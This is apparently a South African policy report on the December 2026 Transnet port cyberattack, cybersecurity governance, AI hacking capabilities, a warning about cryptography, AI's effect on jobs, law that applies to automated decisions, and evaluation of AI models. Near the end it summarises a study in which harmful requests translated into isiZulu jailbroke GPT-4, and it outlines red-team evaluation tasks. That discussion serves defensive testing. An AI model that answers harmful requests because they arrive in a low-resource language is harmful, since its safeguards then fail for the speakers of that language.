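Transnet Port Terminals, a state company, found the software on Friday 4 December in Navis, the system that runs its container terminals. *Supply chain backlogs amid Transnet security incident* (Malinga, 2026) reports that the company took Navis offline as a precaution, which disrupted all five terminals. On Sunday it declared force majeure, which excuses a company from contract duties that events beyond its control prevent it from meeting. ABC News' *South Africa's ports operator races to restore container terminal operations after cyberattack* (2026) reports that staff regained access to Navis on Monday and that Transnet planned to restart the terminals two at a time. Transnet says it has found no sign of stolen data. It has not identified the source of the software, and nothing published by 7 December suggests that the attackers used AI.

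Other attacks have had very different effects:

| Public body | Date | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Government pensions administrator | February 2024 | Shut down all its systems |
| National Health Laboratory Service | June 2024 | Delayed test results for public hospitals and clinics for weeks |
| Statistics South Africa | March 2026 | Breach of staff and recruitment systems; ransom demand of R1.7 million |
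| Rand Water | September 2026 | Damaged servers; no effect on water supply |
| Government communications agency | October 2026 | Possible leak of job applicants' personal details |
| KwaZulu-Natal agriculture department | Reported in December 2026 | Locked staff out of its systems |
| Transnet Port Terminals | December 2026 | Disrupted five container terminals |

Rand Water, which supplies more than 16 million people, coped best. Its technicians spotted the intruder at night but too late to save some servers, according to *Hackers breach Rand Water's defences* (Mawson, 2026). The utility switched to a backup site near Pretoria. Without it, its debt officer said, "we were going to be in big trouble". Similarly, Scrolla.Africa reports that the independently operated Durban Gateway Terminal kept working through the Transnet outage because it has its own systems.

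The attack on the pensions administrator shows the harm that neglecting maintenance can do. The attackers got in through unpatched flaws or compromised login details, according to allAfrica's *SA Is Under Cyber Siege and the Situation Will Only Get Worse* (2026). In KwaZulu-Natal, the agriculture department acted after suspicious activity involving about US$1.38 million, and says it lost no public money (The Rio Times' *South Africa Farm Department Locks Staff Out* (2026)).

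Adams (2026) writes in *SA’s ransomware problem is hiding a much bigger question* that recent incidents mostly look like crime, though he treats that as the start of the inquiry. It is too early to say whether the Transnet attack fits that pattern. Noëlle Van der Waag-Cowling, a cybersecurity researcher at Stellenbosch University, told the Associated Press that investigators did not yet know whether the attackers wanted data or disruption. She also warned that relying on a few large state operators leaves essential services vulnerable. Ransomware stopped the ports in much the same way in July 2021, forcing staff to process cargo by hand.

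### Who defends the state

A framework Cabinet approved in 2012 divides cybersecurity work among several bodies. The State Security Agency, the civilian intelligence service, coordinates this work and runs the response team for government departments. The communications department runs the Cybersecurity Hub, a response team for businesses and the public. The police investigate crimes, the military prepares for cyberwarfare, and the Information Regulator oversees the protection of personal data.

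The government communications agency therefore had to tell the regulator, the police and the State Security Agency about the breach it discovered on 24 October. *GCIS warns of information breach* (Mzekandaba, 2026) also reports that South African organisations sent the regulator 788 breach notifications in the first three months of 2026, or nearly nine a day. The law requires these notices, so the number shows that organisations are reporting breaches as well as experiencing them.

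It is less clear who can make a port or a water utility fix a weakness before an attack. The Cybercrimes Act, most of which took effect in December 2021, criminalises hacking, cyber fraud and cyber extortion. The original bill also had chapters on protecting critical information systems, but the government cut them in 2018, and no general cybersecurity law has replaced them. Banks face stricter rules, as financial regulators have required them since June 2025 to test their defences and report serious incidents quickly.

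Fining a government department does little to discipline it, because the fine moves public money from one part of the state to another. In July 2023 the Information Regulator fined the justice department R5 million after a ransomware attack, because the department had failed to show that it had renewed lapsed antivirus and intrusion-detection licences.

The government can act faster with its own companies because it doesn't have to wait for a new law. Transport minister Barbara Creecy said after the port attack that the government, as a shareholder, took it seriously. State companies sign yearly performance agreements with their ministers, so Creecy could require Transnet to prove that each terminal can run from a backup or by hand. The action plan could ask other ministers to do the same. The communications department should support this, since its director-general called cybersecurity central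 to national security in October (Jordan-Dyani (2026), in *Why cybersecurity is now a national security issue for South Africa*).

### AI and the attackers

When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can compare the new version with the old one to find the flaw and attack anyone who has not updated. Writing a working attack used to take a skilled person days or weeks. AI models can now do much of this work, which makes it riskier for a department to install updates months late.

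In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding new flaws was unclear.

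Neither Anthropic nor the South African government has announced that any South African public body received this early access. Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks were among the first partners, and Ramaphosa visited all four in November. South African users of these companies' products benefit from the security fixes if they install the updates. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. South African security teams can therefore buy access close to what the first partners had, though the safeguards may block some legitimate work.

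Lee Klarich, product chief at Palo Alto Networks, told Ramaphosa that security had often lagged behind new technology by several years, SAnews reports. He thought AI offered a chance to develop the two together. His company sells security products, but the point is sound. A department that plans to use AI to manage patient appointments should pay for the system's security at the same time.

### The warning about encryption

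On 5 December, the day after Transnet found the malicious software, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) reported that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies informed the US government first, and are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. They see no immediate threat to the public.

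The weaknesses do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to resist future quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027. The discovery gives governments reason to switch sooner than they had planned, too. Three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the change. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was valid, according to The Record. South Africa's government has not said whether it was briefed.

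South Africa does not need the secret details to begin. The work has a fairly standard order:

1. List every system that uses encryption or digital signatures, including tax filing, the population register, payment systems and remote controls at ports and water plants.
2. Identify information that must stay secret for decades, such as health and intelligence records. Someone can copy it in encrypted form today and read it once the encryption fails.
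3. Require support for the new standards in every new technology contract.
4. Update the most important systems first, and replace equipment that cannot be updated.

Cloud companies and browser makers will do much of the work for ordinary websites. Old industrial equipment will be harder, and the chips in identity cards may be too. The first and third steps cost little and would fit easily into a 90-day plan.

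### How many jobs are exposed

Statistics South Africa counted 8.6 million unemployed people between July and September 2026, a rate of 33.7%, Scrolla.Africa reports. Those figures imply that about 16.9 million people had work. The economy gained 101,000 jobs in that quarter, but unemployment still rose because even more people were looking for work. The unemployment rate has been above 20% for more than two decades, so AI did not create this problem, but people who lose their jobs to AI will be looking for new ones in a very weak labour market.

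Estimates of how many jobs AI could affect depend heavily on what counts as affected. *Generative AI and Jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues, 2025), written for the International Labour Organization, provides one of the more careful estimates. The researchers asked 1,640 workers in Poland how far AI could automate tasks in their occupations, had experts review the answers, and used an AI model to extend the scores to nearly 30,000 tasks. They estimated that a quarter of the world's workers were in occupations with some exposure, but only 3.3% were in the most exposed group, which is mainly clerical.

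In 2024, International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff estimated that 40% of jobs in emerging economies were highly exposed to AI. They expected AI to help workers in about 16% of all jobs in these economies, and thought it more likely to replace them in about 24%.

| Measure | Share of jobs | Equivalent in South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed group (International Labour Organization, world) | 3.3% | 560,000 |
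| Any exposure (International Labour Organization, world) | 25% | 4.2 million |
| Exposed, with replacement more likely (IMF, emerging economies) | 24% | 4.1 million |

The last column gives only a rough idea of the scale, because it applies international averages to South Africa. The true figures are probably higher on the International Labour Organization's measures, since South Africa has far fewer farmers and more office workers than the world average. Both studies estimate what AI could do, not how many workers will be dismissed, and models have improved a good deal since the research was done.

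### Call centres

Call centres and related outsourcing employ roughly 270,000 people in South Africa, according to industry figures, and give many young people their first job. In 2025 the consultancy Genesis Analytics and the research firm Caribou estimated that AI could automate up to 40% of the tasks in African outsourcing by 2030. Women's tasks were more exposed than men's.

The best evidence from a real workplace is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of about 5,000 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, whose employer introduced an assistant that suggested replies. The agents solved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least experienced gained about 30%, while the most experienced gained very little.

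If South African agents became 15% more productive and the number of calls stayed the same, companies would need about 35,000 fewer agents, a 13% cut. But lower costs could also win more foreign contracts. The study tested an assistant that helped agents, and software that answers customers by itself is a greater threat to their jobs. An agent who earns R10,000 a month and handles 60 conversations a day costs about R8 per conversation in wages. At the prices assumed earlier for a service like SARS's assistant, the model would cost about 23 cents per conversation. Speech costs more than text, and difficult calls still need a person, but low wages will not protect these jobs for long.

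### Retraining and the unions

South Africa already funds training through a skills levy. Employers with a payroll above R500,000 a year pay 1% of it, and most of the money goes to 21 sector training authorities. For a call centre agent on R10,000 a month, the levy is R1,200 a year, which would cover a short course but not retraining for a new career. The authorities also have a poor reputation. In July 2025 Ramaphosa dismissed the higher education minister, Nobuhle Nkabane, after a controversy over appointments to their boards.

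A separate scheme helps companies in difficulty avoid dismissals. It can pay workers up to 75% of their basic salary, subject to a cap, for up to a year while they train. The scheme suits firms that expect to recover, so a profitable call centre that no longer needs some of its agents may not qualify. The plan could propose extending the scheme to jobs that technology has replaced.

Private courses are easier to find. Microsoft promised in January 2025 to train a million South Africans in AI skills by 2026. Such totals usually include people who took a short online course, so the number who found work or kept a job afterwards would be a more useful measure.

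Choosing which skills to teach is also difficult. According to Scrolla.Africa, the World Bank reported in August 2026 that South African technology companies could not find enough people with programming, networking and online security skills, although many graduates were unemployed. Programming is a risky choice for a beginner because AI is improving at it quickly. Security looks safer, and this year's attacks suggest that the state could employ many of the people it trains.

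The unions' main demand is to negotiate before employers introduce technology that replaces workers. In 2019 the finance union Sasbo, backed by Cosatu, the largest union federation, planned a national strike over bank job losses that it linked to digital banking. Standard Bank had announced plans to close 91 branches, affecting about 1,200 jobs. The Labour Court stopped the strike the day before it was due to start. The banks argued correctly that customers had moved online, but the workers who had served them still needed other jobs.

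Ramaphosa told Palo Alto Networks that he wanted "AI that is going to protect working people", with retraining for those whose tasks it takes over. He has also promised organised labour and civil society places in later delegations. They may have a stronger claim to be consulted at home. The law that created the National Economic Development and Labour Council (Nedlac), where government, business, unions and community groups negotiate, requires the council to consider significant changes to social and economic policy before the government implements them. The government could argue that a list of projects is not such a change, but sending the plan to Nedlac would give unions a hearing and might prevent a later dispute.

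### Laws that already apply

South Africa has no AI Act, but most uses of AI fall under existing laws:

| Law | What it requires | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of Personal Information Act | Lawful and secure use of personal information, and limits on fully automated decisions | Information Regulator and courts |
| National Credit Act | Reasons for refusing credit, and no discriminatory scoring | National Credit Regulator and a tribunal |
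| Consumer Protection Act | Compensation for harm from defective goods, including software | National Consumer Commission and courts |
| Copyright Act | Permission to copy protected work, with narrow exceptions | Courts |
| Employment Equity Act | Fair and scientifically valid tests of workers and job applicants | Labour dispute commission (CCMA) and Labour Court |
| Labour Relations Act | Consultation before dismissals caused by new technology | CCMA and Labour Court |

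Under South African consumer law, a patient injured by faulty software in a medical device can claim from the producer, importer, distributor or retailer without proving negligence. But the claim must arise from an injury or damage to property, so someone who loses savings because of a chatbot's bad advice would have to rely on other laws.

Copyright law is less settled. For a computer-generated work, the Copyright Act treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author, a rule decades older than modern AI. The Act has no specific exception for training AI models on other people's work. Parliament passed an amendment bill in 2024 that would allow "fair use", a more flexible exception, but Ramaphosa doubted it was constitutional and referred it to the Constitutional Court. Copyright law also affects his third priority, because local developers need text in South African languages.

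Employment law delays dismissals more than it prevents them. Suppose a call centre with 200 employees buys an AI system and wants to dismiss 26 of them. It must consult those workers or their union, disclose its reasons and discuss alternatives, but it does not need their agreement. This process normally takes at least 60 days. An agent with three years' service and a salary of R10,000 a month would be entitled to about R6,900 in severance pay, plus notice pay and any leave owed.

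### What a person can do about a refused loan

Suppose a nurse applies for a R50,000 loan on her bank's app, and software refuses it within seconds. No employee has looked at the application. She can take several steps:

1. **Ask for the reason.** Under the National Credit Act, the bank must give her the main reason in writing if she asks. If it relied on a bad credit record, it must tell her which credit bureau supplied it.
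2. **Correct the record.** She can get a free credit report once a year and challenge any errors. The bureau must investigate and remove information it cannot support.
3. **Challenge the automated decision.** Section 71 of the Protection of Personal Information Act restricts decisions that have legal or substantial effects on someone and rely solely on automated profiling, including of creditworthiness. Because the bank refused her request, it can rely on the exception for contracts only if it protects her interests. It must explain enough of the system's logic for her to respond, and let her do so.
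4. **Complain.** The National Financial Ombud can examine the bank's conduct without charge. She can also complain to the Information Regulator, or go to an Equality Court if she suspects discrimination.

If the cause was an old debt that she has already repaid, these steps may well get her the loan. Otherwise, her protection is limited. Section 71 lets her argue against the decision but does not expressly entitle her to a new one made by a person. It covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so the bank could argue that it does not apply if an employee approved the software's recommendation, even after a brief look. The bank can also explain its reasons clearly and still refuse the loan, as long as they are reasonable commercial reasons.

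Discrimination is the hardest problem for her to prove. The National Credit Act bans scoring models based on race, sex and other grounds protected by the Constitution. But a model that doesn't use race could still lower her score because of her address, and addresses in South African cities still reflect apartheid's racial zoning. She sees only her own result. Finding a pattern would require comparing thousands of decisions, which only the bank or a regulator with access to its data could do.

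A good task for the action plan would be to have the credit, data and financial regulators jointly test a few large lenders' models and publish what they find. They already have investigative powers, so they would need data scientists more than new legislation. If the nurse had applied for a social grant instead, she could also have asked for written reasons under administrative law, which binds the state but generally not a private bank.

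### Independent evaluation

SAnews reports that Ramaphosa called in his newsletter for "independent evaluation" of advanced AI systems, which is different from checking a bank's scoring model. An evaluator of a frontier model might give it hacking tasks on a sealed network, try to get dangerous instructions out of it, and watch how it behaves when given tools and a goal. This work requires specialists, secure computers and, ideally, access to the model before its release.

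South Africa has no public body able to do this for the most capable models. The withdrawn draft policy proposed a National AI Safety Institute, but nobody has created it. The state research council has security specialists, and the University of Cape Town has a research group on AI safety, but neither has the job of testing frontier models for the government. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the leading public evaluators, has had a budget of about £66 million a year. That is roughly R1.5 billion, or five times what South Africa is spending this year on its national research computing and data services.

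Money would not secure access to foreign models either. South African law does not require foreign developers to submit models for testing, and they have little reason to delay a release for a small market. Cooperation with other governments is more realistic. When governments launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, Kenya was the only African member. In one of the network's joint exercises, evaluators tested models in ten languages, including Kiswahili.

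South Africa could contribute most on languages. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful requests with an ordinary online translator. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 53% of them in isiZulu, compared with fewer than 1% in English. Developers have replaced that model several times since, and newer models may do much better. But isiZulu is the most widely spoken home language in South Africa, so the government should know the current figure before it puts a chatbot in clinics.

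A small team at a university or the research council could run that test on any publicly available model, in all the official written languages, and repeat it with each major release. For the more dangerous capabilities, South Africa could read other institutes' results. It could also require suppliers to disclose independent evaluations before the state buys their systems, and suppliers that want government contracts would have a reason to agree.
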